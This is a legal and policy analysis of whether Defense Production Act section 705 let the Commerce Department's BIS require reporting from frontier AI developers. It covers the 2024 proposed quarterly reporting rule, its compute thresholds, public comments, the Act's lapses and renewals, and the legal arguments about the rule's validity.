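The literal reading has several weaknesses. "Property" comes at the end of a list of books, records, writings and premises, and courts often interpret a general word in light of the words around it. Read that way, "property" suggests things an inspector can look at, such as a factory's stock. Looking at a model's weights would reveal very little, since they are billions of numbers. To learn what a model can do, officials would have to run it and ask it questions, which a judge might consider use or testing rather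 than inspection.

BIS's own rules, in Part 702, would have been another obstacle to inspections. Their opening section repeats the statute's inspection power, but their procedures cover only surveys and other requests for information. Congress told the president to issue regulations defining how officials settle the scope of an "investigation, inspection, or inquiry." Part 702 does this for surveys but not for inspections, so a company could have argued that BIS had to write inspection rules before it could inspect.

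Enforcing an inspection would also have been less direct, because court orders under section 705 can only require testimony or documents. The government would probably have had to prosecute the company or use section 706, which lets a court order compliance with any part of the Act. The company could also have invoked the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

However, "any person" and "property" are broad terms, and a judge who read them literally could have sided with BIS, especially if BIS had asked for a narrow inspection with a clear link to defense. Bullock and colleagues wrote that section 705 could, in theory, justify a broad range of efforts to track AI development.

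No court appears to have ruled on the question, and BIS does not appear to have tried. Biden's order did not mention inspection, and officials relied on companies' promises for access to models. BIS had been cautious about its powers over property before. In 2015 a public commenter on the draft survey rules mentioned one case in which the government had used the Act to seize equipment from telecommunications companies, but was not alarmed by it. BIS still replied that it did not seize property under the Act "in connection with criminal charges" and that its rules did not mention seizure. Seizing is different from inspecting, but the reply suggests that BIS did not want people to think its surveys gave it power over property.

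### Is section 705 in force?

As of December 5, 2026, section 705 is in force, but most of the Act is due to expire on December 11. Congress has always made the Act temporary and has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, by the count of Taxpayers for Common Sense. A 2018 renewal lasted until September 30, 2025, when most of the government's powers under the Act expired while Congress was still debating changes to the law (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025, *Defense Production Act Lapse*).

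The lapse lasted about six weeks. Trump signed a stopgap spending law on November 12, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025), which revived the Act until January 30, 2026. The annual defense law passed in December then extended the Act to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). On September 2 Trump signed another stopgap, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A section of that law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended the Act to December 11.

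It is unclear whether the government lost its survey power during the lapse. Section 705 applies while the Act "is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter." On its face, this let BIS keep demanding information after September 30, 2025. But a separate section ends most of Title VII on the expiry date, and section 705 is not among the few exempt provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

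One way to reconcile the two is to treat the extra two years as time to deal with matters that arose before the Act expired, such as investigating a company's earlier violation. That fits the requirement that the information serve the Act's "enforcement" or "administration," since there is not much to administer once the main powers have expired. A new survey of AI developers would be harder to justify on this reading. Section 706 supports the same reading because it preserves lawsuits and prosecutions over offenses committed before the expiry date. A company that willfully ignored a survey in August 2025 could still have faced charges in October.

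The next deadline may bring the same uncertainty. The House's DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. In late November lawmakers were discussing another stopgap spending bill to keep the government open after December 11 (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*). Congress has used such bills for two of its last three extensions of the Act and could do so again.

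## What would the 2024 proposed rule have required?

The January 2024 survey gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) one set of answers but no regular way to update them. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024), the survey rules then in force did not require automatic reporting, so nobody had to report until BIS sent a survey. On September 9, 2024, BIS proposed adding a new section to those rules, 15 CFR 702.7, which would have permanently required AI developers and owners of large computing clusters to report every quarter.

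A proposed rule is not binding. The public had until October 11 to comment, and BIS could then have published a final version, with or without changes. It never did, so no company had to file one of these notices.

### Who had to report

BIS proposed to apply the duty to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, any individual located in the United States, and any organization set up under American law, including its foreign branches. Universities, research centers and nonprofits counted as companies. The definition did not list subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so a developer might have argued that a foreign subsidiary's training run was exempt. BIS could have answered that the American parent had planned the run.

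Few of these people would ever have had anything to report. According to the text in the Federal Register, a covered person had to notify BIS only if it engaged in one of two "applicable activities" or planned to do so within six months:

- conducting "any AI model training run" of more than 10²⁶ operations; or
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, with its machines connected at more than 300 gigabits (billions of bits) per second.

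The reporting requirement for models would have depended only on the amount of computation used in training. BIS wrote in the introduction that it meant the rule for dual-use foundation models, but "any AI model" would also have covered a weather model above the threshold. Its developer would have had to notify BIS, which would have learned from the developer's answers that the model was harmless. The advantage over the order's definition was that a company wouldn't have had to decide whether a model was dangerous before training it.

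BIS was less clear about where one training run ends and another begins. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This includes pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and the fine-tuning that follows. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 5 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning. Each is below the threshold, but the total, 1.3 × 10²⁶, is above it. BIS did not say whether to add them up. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2024) found the definition unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that companies would not have to report.

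### How the thresholds differed from the order's

BIS kept the main threshold for models from Biden's order but changed the one for clusters. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) includes the order's definition of a cluster. Chaudhry submitted this comment for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

| | Biden's order | BIS's proposal |
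|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Training mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Theoretical speed of a cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰, "without sparsity" |
| Connection between machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of machines | In a single data center | No condition |

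Raising the minimum connection speed would have narrowed the cluster definition by excluding clusters with slower networks. Dropping the single-data-center requirement would have widened it to include a cluster spread over several buildings, as long as a chain of fast links joined all its machines. BIS did not explain either change, and CCIA described the thresholds in its comment as based on the order's.

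"Without sparsity" means that a chip's maximum speed is measured without assuming it can skip multiplications by zero. Some chips can do this, and their makers may advertise a higher maximum that assumes many zeros. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. BIS counted each such step as two operations rather than one, in line with industry practice. A run of 6 × 10²⁵ steps would therefore have counted as 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and crossed the threshold.

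BIS did not specify which numerical precision to use when calculating a cluster's theoretical maximum speed. Chips generally work faster on numbers with fewer digits, so the maximum depends on the precision used.

The cluster threshold covered roughly the machines on which a company could train a reportable model in weeks. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second would need at least 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At a third of the maximum, the same run would take about 35 days.

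### The reporting calendar

Under the proposed rule, notices were due by email to a dedicated address on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each had to list the applicable activities planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company had 30 calendar days to answer. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct it, and BIS could keep sending it back until it was complete. The company had seven days to answer questions that only sought to clarify an earlier answer, and the rule set no deadlines for BIS.

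A developer planning a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations for August 2025 would have had to report it by April 15, 2025, in the notice covering plans through October 15. The previous notice, due January 15, would have covered plans only through July 15. If BIS had sent questions on April 22, the developer would have had to answer by May 22. If BIS had found the answers incomplete on June 2, the developer would have had to submit a corrected version by June 16, more than a month before training started.

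The developer's duties would have lasted much longer than the run. The developer would have reported the run again in July, while it was still planned, and in October, as an activity of the past quarter. It would then have had to affirm "no applicable activities" for each of the next seven quarters, with the last affirmation due on July 15, 2027. One month of training would have required ten notices over more than two years, although seven of them could have been one line each.

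BIS presumably wanted the seven affirmations so that officials would not have to guess whether a company that sent no reports had stopped training large models or only stopped reporting. A company that had never crossed a threshold would not have had to send anything.

The schedule would have worked less well for sudden decisions. A developer that decided on April 16 to start training at once would not have owed a notice until July 15, 90 days later. By then, it could have finished a 10²⁶-operation run on a cluster at the threshold, running at a third of its maximum speed. It is also unclear whether the July notice would have had to mention the run. BIS wrote in its introduction that reports would cover activities "that occurred during that quarter," but the rule itself asked for activities planned in the six months after the notice. A judge would probably have read the two together and required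 the report, though BIS could have removed the doubt by adding a few words.

The treatment of existing clusters had a similar flaw. Biden's order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, whereas BIS listed "coming into possession" of one. Under a literal reading, a company that already owned its cluster when the rule took effect would have had nothing to report, and a company that had reported a new cluster could have sent affirmations from the next quarter on. The rule's introduction, however, described companies filing for as long as they met the requirements, with a simple notice if nothing had changed. Three industry groups asked BIS which reading it intended.

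### What BIS could ask

BIS's questions "must address, but may not be limited to" four topics: work on dual-use foundation models and how that work is protected, the ownership and security of model weights, the results of red-team tests, and other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. The first three come from Biden's order, and BIS added the fourth.

The phrase "may not be limited to" matters more than the list, because it would have let BIS ask about anything within its power under the Defense Production Act without amending the rule. Bullock (2024) concluded in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that BIS would get "extremely broad and flexible information-gathering capabilities." He saw this as a strength, because BIS could change its questions as the technology changed.

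BIS would have needed that flexibility from the start, because the order covered computing clusters but none of the four topics mentions them. Under BIS's list, a cloud provider that trained no models of its own would have notified BIS of its cluster and then received questions about model weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a nonprofit, recommended adding a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters. Without it, BIS could have asked about these only under the open-ended phrase.

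BIS asked for the results of "relevant" red-team tests without defining "relevant" or citing NIST's guidance, although the AI Safety Institute's draft guidance had been public since July. The institute's work would therefore have influenced the reports only if BIS chose to use it when writing its questions.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the institute's draft advised developers to judge a model by its capabilities, whereas BIS relied on computation. It asked BIS to adopt the institute's approach so that both Commerce Department offices would identify the same models.

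BIS also defined "knowledge" by reference to its export regulations but never used the term in the new section. The definition may have come from an earlier draft in which a company's duty depended on what it knew.

### How much work, for how many companies?

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds when it published the proposal, all of them "well-resourced technology companies." Citing data from the research group Epoch AI, BIS wrote that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the threshold for models. It expected the number of companies above the thresholds to grow over the next few years.

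The Commerce Department estimated that complying with the rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Spread over 15 companies, this is about 333 hours each, or two months of work for one person. An ordinary industrial base survey takes a company 8 to 14 hours.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents American business, wrote that 333 hours was the most BIS expected any respondent to need, and that its members thought this too low. But 333 hours was the lowest average compatible with BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours in total. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours. CCIA wrote that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work, and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) agreed. None of the three groups gave its own estimate.

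The Chamber said that answering BIS's questions would take time from computer operators, model developers, testers, the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers who advise them all. This is plausible, and it shows that the burden lay in answering the questions, because the notice itself was, as Bullock put it, an email or two every few months.

Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) disagreed, arguing that the cost was minimal compared with the cost of building large models or running the clusters. That seems right, since even 50,000 hours, ten times BIS's estimate, would amount to about 25 full-time employees across the whole industry.

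### How often should companies report?

Commenters disagreed mainly about how often companies should report. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted annual reports. CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. CCIA argued that quarterly reports would burden BIS too, because officials would have to review large amounts of information quickly. SIIA worried about start-ups, but BIS did not think any small company could afford to cross the thresholds.

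The leading developers asked for lighter requirements. According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted to report only twice a year, with more time to answer, clearer definitions and better security. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. Neither objected to compulsory reporting itself. Bullock took this as a sign that a lawsuit was unlikely, since the companies that had to report were best placed to sue. He noted that they had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. Americans for Prosperity Foundation did object on principle, arguing that the Defense Production Act was an emergency law.

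Researchers and advocacy groups supported quarterly reports or wanted faster reporting. MIRI called the quarterly schedule "generally appropriate" but warned that reporting less often than every six months would be insufficient. It also noted that, with fixed dates, a company might start a risky training run just after filing. It recommended that companies tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week, if they unexpectedly decide to train a model above the threshold. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also called for reports outside the schedule, to catch sudden breakthroughs.

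Chaudhry raised a different gap, which was that a company might report a training run on time and then discover weeks later that the model could do something nobody had expected. Chaudhry wanted companies to report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week. This would have been a bigger change than MIRI's proposal, because the duty to report would depend on what a model turned out to do, and companies would have to judge which unexpected abilities were serious enough to report.

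The critics of annual reporting were right. Each notice covered the next six months, so a company filing only on April 15 would never have given advance notice of a run planned for November. BIS could have fixed this by extending the forecast to a year, but SIIA and the Chamber did not suggest it, and MIRI doubted that developers could foresee even six months of their own work. Filing twice a year would have closed the gap for runs planned well ahead, but the longest delay in reporting sudden decisions would have doubled to about six months. Anthropic's request was therefore compatible with BIS's purpose if BIS also required prompt notices for unplanned runs, while the Chamber's was not.

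### Who should see the answers?

BIS wrote that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on collecting and storing it. A file describing where the weights of every leading American model are kept and how they are protected would be a valuable target for spies.

Nearly everyone thought email was a poor choice. SIIA described sending an encrypted attachment and then emailing the password separately, which gives no protection if an intruder has access to the inbox. It proposed a portal like the one that CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, uses to collect software makers' statements on security, and it wanted BIS to keep the answers isolated from other systems. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. The criticism was partly premature, because the rule prescribed email only for the notices, and BIS would have specified in its instructions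 how to submit answers. But even a notice would have revealed that a company planned a very large training run, and roughly when.

Industry groups also asked BIS to state that the answers were exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records. BIS had already promised to keep the answers confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Stating the exemption explicitly would have required little of BIS and spared companies from relying on their lawyers' reading of two statutes.

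Commenters still disagreed about sharing the information within the government. According to Bullock, OpenAI wanted BIS to use it for the "sole purpose" given in Biden's order, ensuring the availability of safe and reliable AI. SIIA asked BIS to collect only what its national defense purpose required. MIRI thought the data's sensitivity should not excuse weak oversight, and proposed three levels of secrecy. Technical secrets, the location of weights and cybersecurity details would get the highest protection. Results of tests for dangerous abilities would go to the AI Safety Institute and other trusted bodies but not to the public. Harmless general information could circulate more freely.

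IAPS went further and suggested that BIS might become a clearing house, sorting reports and passing critical ones to other organizations. This would have made the reports more useful, since BIS's staff were not specialists in testing AI, but it would also have created more places where the information could leak. MIRI's version was more cautious. It addressed a gap in the proposal, in which BIS explained why the government needed safety test results but named no office to evaluate them.

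### What should they have to disclose?

Industry wanted BIS to ask for less information. SIIA argued that too much data would make the answers less useful to BIS, and suggested concentrating on points critical to national security. It also requested changes to the existing survey, which give some indication of what BIS had asked. The survey evidently requested scores on benchmarks of general performance, which SIIA called imperfect and open to gaming. SIIA wanted BIS to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development and more on whether it had the right safeguards, and objected to treating outside evaluators as if they could decide whether a model was fit for release. BIS had probably asked about both pauses and outside evaluators.

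Advocates of stricter oversight wanted BIS to ask for more. Chaudhry recommended that companies hand over the raw data from red-team tests, along with anonymous profiles of the testers listing their expertise and any financial ties to the company. The reasoning was that companies usually report averages, which can hide a rare but catastrophic result. If a model gives useful help with a biological weapon in two attempts out of a hundred, its average score will look reassuring, but an attacker can try a hundred times. Testers' backgrounds matter because people who know little biology may see no danger in an answer that would alarm a virologist.

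This argument supports reporting distributions and outliers more strongly than reporting all the raw data. Chaudhry accepted this and proposed that companies at least report the range of results where they could not share the data. BIS would also have needed staff who could interpret transcripts of experts' attempts to build weapons, and it did not say that it had them.

IAPS and the Future of Life Institute both wanted employees to be able to report to BIS directly. Under the proposal, BIS would hear only from the company, so it would get an inaccurate account if the company misjudged or concealed a danger. The Future of Life Institute also called for a registry of large collections of advanced chips, with reports from chipmakers, data centers and buyers that officials could compare with the developers' notices. MIRI proposed questions about cloud customers who stayed just below the threshold.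 All these ideas addressed the same weakness. If a company crossed a threshold and failed to report it, BIS could find out independently only from the company's clusters, press releases and power bills.

The Center for Data Innovation objected to the scope on behalf of open-source developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to use. BIS wanted to know who owned and possessed the weights, which may be unclear in a project with contributors in several countries. The objection has little force for volunteers, who would need the computing power of a very rich company to reach 10²⁶ operations. It matters more for a large company that publishes its weights, because once anyone can download them, the company cannot list everyone who has them, and measures to protect them from theft have no purpose.

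BIS does not seem to have replied publicly to any of these comments. An agency normally responds in the introduction to its final rule, and BIS never published a final rule.

### Was 10²⁶ operations the right threshold?

The main objection to the threshold was that computation is a poor measure of danger. The Center for Data Innovation argued that a model trained with little computation could be riskier than a much larger one, and wanted BIS to set performance thresholds instead. MIRI agreed that the measure was imperfect and gave three reasons. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Fine-tuning, better prompts and access to software tools can each improve a model greatly with little extra computation. A model can also do better if it spends more computation on each answer, as OpenAI's o1 had shown a month earlier.

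MIRI and the Center for AI Policy nevertheless supported the computation threshold for the time being. Their position follows from the rule's purpose, since BIS wanted to hear about models before training began, when a developer can estimate computation but not performance. A performance threshold would have delayed the first notice until the end of training, so it could have served as an additional trigger for finished models but not as a replacement. SIIA and CCIA also accepted computation as the measure, and asked only that all companies count it the same way, using methods that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed.

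The disagreement was about how soon the threshold would go out of date. MIRI wrote that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. On that trend, if a model took 10²⁶ operations in October 2024, an equally capable one would take about a tenth as many 26 months later. MIRI therefore expected that BIS might have to lower the threshold. BIS seems to have expected to raise it, since it wrote that updating the conditions "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time."

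Later evidence favors MIRI. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He wrote that some of these models had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. If BIS's rule had been in force with its original threshold, training the models below it would not by itself have required a notice.

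BIS might still have learned about some models trained below the computation threshold. A developer that acquired a large enough cluster would have had to report it, whatever it trained there. Once a company had filed any notice, BIS's questions also covered "any dual-use foundation models," a term defined without a minimum amount of computation. A single training run above the threshold could therefore have let BIS ask about the company's smaller models. The company could have objected that BIS's introduction described the rule as intended for models that met its technical conditions, but the rule's open-ended phrase about the topics of BIS's questions would have weakened that argument.

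A developer that rented its computers and kept every run below 10²⁶ operations would not have had to report. MIRI wanted BIS to revise the thresholds using the information it collected, but notices would have come only from companies above the threshold, so BIS could not have learned from them how capable the models below it had become. BIS would have needed another source, such as the AI Safety Institute's tests or public benchmarks.

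### What became of the rule

In October 2024, Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version in the near future unless the next administration changed course. BIS was still working toward that on December 30, when Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024), a summary of the government's published list of planned regulations, placed the reporting rule at the "Final Rule Stage."

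Trump revoked Biden's order three weeks later, on January 20, 2025. The revocation did not automatically cancel the proposal. BIS had also cited two other sources of authority that remained in force, the Defense Production Act and Obama's 2012 order delegating powers under the Act. It could have removed the citation to Biden's order and finished the rule under the other two, perhaps after inviting new comments. But BIS no longer had instructions to do so, and most of the rule's content came from the revoked order.

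BIS nevertheless kept the reporting rule on its regulatory agenda. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (September 8, 2025) reported that the spring 2025 agenda still listed it at the "Final Rule Stage." By the date of that article, BIS would have received the first two notices in the worked example, due in April and July. The same agenda included a plan to rescind another Biden rule on AI, which restricted exports of advanced chips, so officials had reviewed at least some of the AI entries. Listing a rule does not commit an agency to act on it, and officials may have left this one in place by oversight or to keep the option open.

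By 2026 the rule did not appear to be a priority. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three important BIS rules, on AI exports, copper tariffs and drones. It also mentions planned changes to the regulations that include the industrial base surveys, but gives only the copper rule as an example. The department published the full list, its *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), on August 14, 2026. BIS does not appear to have finished the reporting rule or formally withdrawn it.

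## Was it lawful to use the Defense Production Act this way?

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act probably allowed BIS to require most of the information it wanted, although no court decided the question. Both sides agreed that Biden needed a statute to make companies report, but they disagreed about whether section 705 covered AI developers, many of whom had never sold anything to the military.

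The most detailed case against Biden's use of the Act is Mehra (2025), *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Ashley Mehra was then a second-year student at Yale Law School. The main defense had appeared six months earlier in the memo by Bullock and colleagues, who called the objections raised by then "legally dubious." Mehra accepted that a narrower order could be lawful, and Bullock and colleagues accepted that parts of Biden's order were unusual.

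### The campaign against the order

On January 26, 2024, the day BIS sent its first compulsory survey, Politico published an article on what it called the campaign to take down Biden's order. Bullock and colleagues, who cite the article, name Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups as the order's critics.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, sued for documents the same day. It had asked the Commerce Department and NIST in November 2023 for records explaining why the administration had used the Defense Production Act, and neither had replied. The suit did not challenge the order, though the title of the announcement, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), suggests that it did. Companies would still have had to answer the survey if the foundation had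 won.

A week later, Utah's attorney general, Sean Reyes, and his counterparts in 19 other states wrote to Raimondo. According to the Utah Attorney General, they argued that the Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology. They also feared that officials would use AI rules to suppress opinions as "disinformation." The states were answering a request for comments on NIST's work, which was voluntary, but their main legal complaint concerned the reports that BIS was collecting. The Commerce Department did not respond to Fox News's inquiry about the letter.

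House Republicans took up the argument at a hearing on March 21, 2024, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chaired the hearing, called the use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal." Three witnesses from free-market groups agreed that Biden had overreached: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the Democrats had invited, defended the order.

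The Act was due to expire in September 2025, which also gave critics a chance to change the law. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* urged Congress to consider targeted reforms before renewing it. So far Congress has extended the Act only for short periods.

### The government's theory

The justification that BIS published with its proposed rule rested on the needs of military suppliers. To compete with foreign rivals, BIS argued, they would have to build the most powerful models into their products, so the government had to be ready to make sure that such models were available, reliable and secure. The notice in the Federal Register matches each kind of information to a decision that officials might have to make:

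| Information from companies | Decision it would inform |
|---|---|
| Who is developing models, or has the hardware and plans to do so | Whether to stimulate development or support particular types of model |
| How companies train their models and test their safety | How far military suppliers can use a model, and whether its reliability needs government action |
| How companies protect their models | Which models are secure enough for defense products |
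| What dangerous abilities companies have found | Whether to invest in countermeasures or safeguards against theft and misuse |

The first row fits the Act best, because Title III gives the government money to stimulate production. The last row fits less well, since it treats AI mainly as a danger and only indirectly as something the military needs to buy. BIS tried to make it fit by describing its purpose as preparing the defense industry for attacks by people who use AI.

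BIS also cited the sentence in section 705 on studies of the defense industry. A survey of AI developers sounds much like such a study, so the critics had to show that the sentence did not cover it because of something about AI or about Biden's version of a survey.

### A law about production

The most common complaint was that the Act is meant to increase production, and the order did not do that. Thierer told the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability that Biden had flipped the Act "on its head" by turning a law to encourage production into one that would curtail some kinds of innovation. Chilson argued that there was no shortage for the Act to relieve, because the United States led the world in AI, and that reports would not increase the supply anyway. He told Representative Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, that the goods the order directed companies to produce were "documents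 containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information."

The argument fails because section 705 is a power to demand information, so documents are all anyone has ever produced under it. BIS had been sending compulsory surveys under the Act for years, including the 2012 survey of the space industry. But when Burchett then asked whether the government had used the Act before to extract information from companies, Thierer said he was not aware of it, and Chilson knew of no example before the AI survey.

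BIS also did not have to show a shortage before asking companies questions. A study of whether an industry can meet the military's needs may well conclude that it can, and officials could not use the questions to find a shortage if they had to prove one first.

In a subtler version of the argument, Mehra said that presidents had used the Act to secure tangible things, such as minerals, ventilators and vaccine ingredients, whereas Biden wanted "abstract knowledge" about software that was not in short supply. This is true of the best-known uses of the Act, but Congress did not limit it to tangible goods. The *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1992* define "materials" to include technical information that goes with their use, and "services" to include work needed to develop an industrial resource. The same law counts "emerging or dual use technology" as critical if the president designates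 it.

Safety tests are the hardest kind of information to connect with production. Bullock and colleagues replied that testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as molding plastic parts. They cited a 2018 BIS study of suppliers for the Air Force's C-17 transport plane, which spent more than ten pages on what those companies paid for physical security and cybersecurity. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because the study covered companies' spending, while Biden wanted to know what a product could do in the wrong hands. Even so, a buyer normally wants to know how a product fails before depending on it, and the military was a likely buyer.

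The production argument would have been much stronger against a license or a limit on training, but Section 4.2 contained neither. Thierer's claim that the section would curtail innovation depended on indirect effects, such as Chilson's prediction that some companies would keep their models below the threshold to avoid reporting. That could have happened, but it is an argument about the policy's wisdom rather than its legality.

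### No war and no emergency

Americans for Prosperity wrote above its announcement of the lawsuit, "AI is here to stay. It is a reality, not an emergency." Mace told the hearing that the Act was for times of war or national emergency, and that the new powers had "no logical sunset" because AI was not going away. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) also objected in its comment on BIS's proposal that the reporting was indefinite.

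Section 705 does not mention an emergency. As Bullock and colleagues pointed out, the president only has to determine that the information is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. They thought that, at most, the information might have to be relevant to the national defense.

The 1992 amendments support the view that the government can use the Act's power to collect information outside an emergency. Congress wrote that the country's industrial and technological base matters for security "in peacetime and in time of national emergency." It also specified where an emergency makes a difference. For example, the president may skip several conditions on Title III loans and purchases during a declared national emergency. Congress did not make the power to collect information depend on an emergency.

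The weakest objection is that the Act is only for emergencies, since presidents have used it at other times. According to Mehra, who was arguing that Biden had gone too far, Ronald Reagan used it for research on fiber optics and microelectronics, and Dwight Eisenhower used it to expand mining for the national stockpile.

Mace was right that Biden set no end date for the reporting duty, but the Act was due to expire in September 2025, and without a renewal the duty would have been hard to defend for long after that. This was a loose limit, since Congress routinely renews the Act, but each renewal gave Congress a chance to object.

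### Does AI risk belong to "national defense"?

A week after Biden signed the order, the law firm Morrison Foerster identified the definition of "national defense" as the open question. The term covers military programs, energy, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness. The firm traced emergency preparedness to a disaster-relief law that includes measures to prepare for hazards to civilians.

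Mehra argued that these categories all center on defense against serious threats to the whole country. On her reading, a president may not use the Act for trouble in a single industry unless it has wider consequences for defense. She thought Trump had broken this rule by using the Act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and Biden by using it to speed up baby formula production. The AI order seemed to her another example. She quoted passages from it about fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and job losses, none of which has much to do with the military.

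Those passages come from the opening of the order, where Biden described his aims for the whole document. Most of the later sections did not rely on the Defense Production Act. A judge would have looked mainly at section 4.2, which did. There Biden gave the purpose as ensuring the availability of safe and reliable AI, including for the national defense, and he asked about cyberattacks, stolen model weights and biological weapons.

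Several of the Commerce Department's questions fit the statute well. Mehra noted that "emergency preparedness" covers deliberate harm as well as natural disasters, and that it includes "monitoring for specific dangers of special weapons." A test showing that a chatbot can help a terrorist make a biological weapon is close to that description. She also accepted that ordinary Americans would now count protecting power grids from cyberattack as national security, which would cover tests of a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

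Bullock and colleagues added that a White House council had included "next-generation AI" and "safe and/or secure AI" in its 2022 list of technologies potentially significant to national security, and that the Defense Department was treating AI as critical. Executive branch classifications cannot expand a statute, but these show that BIS did not invent the connection between AI and national security for this purpose.

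Other questions were harder to defend, especially Biden's question about influencing "real or virtual events" and BIS's added category of "other information" on safety and reliability. Under that category, BIS could have asked whether a chatbot gives good medical advice, but it is hard to see how the answer would help the government administer the Defense Production Act.

To decide where the line falls, Mehra relied on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. President Bill Clinton had barred large federal contractors from permanently replacing striking workers. He cited a law that lets the president set policies for government purchasing, and argued that stable labor relations would make contractors more efficient. The court ruled that it could review his order, and set it aside. Mehra concluded from the case that a president who relies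 on a broadly worded law must show a clear "nexus" between his order and the law's purpose, and that a merely theoretical benefit to the country is not enough.

The case helps her less than it seems to. The court ruled against Clinton because his order conflicted with federal labor law, which allowed employers to hire permanent replacements. Nobody identified a law that gave AI developers a comparable right to keep their test results from the government. BIS also tied the reports fairly directly to the needs of military suppliers. But the principle is sound, and it would probably have stopped BIS from using its open-ended category to ask about bias or job losses.

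Mehra agreed that the "broad language" of section 705 would give the president significant discretion over reporting by AI developers, subject to the Act's purposes. She also thought courts would probably defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities as a protection against foreign adversaries. Such an order would need a concrete link to defense, a specific threat and measures that met a tangible need.

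BIS's proposal already met much of this description, since it asked how companies protected their models and gave the defense industry's needs as the reason. Mehra would have dropped the computation threshold and the broader disclosures, which she thought would slow American companies in the race with China. But she also proposed requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, which was more demanding than anything in section 4.2. Biden had asked only for the results of tests that companies had already run, and section 705 would not authorize the government to order a company to train a model in a particular way.

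The definition of national defense was therefore a real limit, but it probably threatened particular questions more than the survey as a whole.

### Surveys that never end

The critics' objection to the continuing duty had more historical support, since BIS's earlier surveys had each collected information only once. Bullock and colleagues conceded that a standing duty was unusual. They also called the order's peacetime use of section 705 "aggressive" and thought it raised "potentially troubling issues relating to executive overreach."

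As evidence, they quoted President George H. W. Bush, who objected to compelling companies to provide industrial data when he signed the amendments to the Act on October 28, 1992. In *Statement on Signing the Defense Production Act Amendments of 1992*, Bush (1992) wrote that doing so would "intrude inappropriately in peacetime" into the lives of people who owned and worked in American businesses. He considered it unnecessary for defense and inconsistent with their liberties.

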